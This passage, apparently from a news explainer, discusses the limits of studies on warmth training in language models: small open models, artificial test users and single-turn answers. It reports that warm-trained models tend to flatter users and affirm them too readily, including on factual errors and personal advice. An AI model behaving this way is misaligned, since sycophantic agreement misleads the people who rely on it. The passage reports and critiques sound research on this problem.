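Most of these experiments used open models much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT, because steering a model requires access to its weights or internal activity, which outsiders don't have for OpenAI's main models. Shapira and colleagues could test GPT-5.6 and Claude only by asking them questions, and had to use models with 7 or 8 billion weights to study internal activity. Ibrahim and colleagues found the effect of warmth training in every model they tried, including GPT-4o, so it isn't limited to small models. But the version of GPT-4o they used was more than a year and a half old when the paper came out.

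The users were artificial too. In one example from the warmth experiment, someone says they are feeling down about everything and then asks whether the Earth is flat. Real users seldom move so abruptly from distress to a factual question, and someone who is grieving may write for an hour before asking one. The models also had to answer in one short reply, so they could not correct a mistake later. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if such messages are rare.

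The experiments could also understate the effects of training a model to be warm. The researchers trained on ordinary conversations, while a company that sells companionship might train on much more emotional ones. They mostly tested questions with a clear right answer, but people also ask ChatGPT whether to leave a partner or forgive a parent. The researchers found early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, where undeserved agreement is harder to detect.
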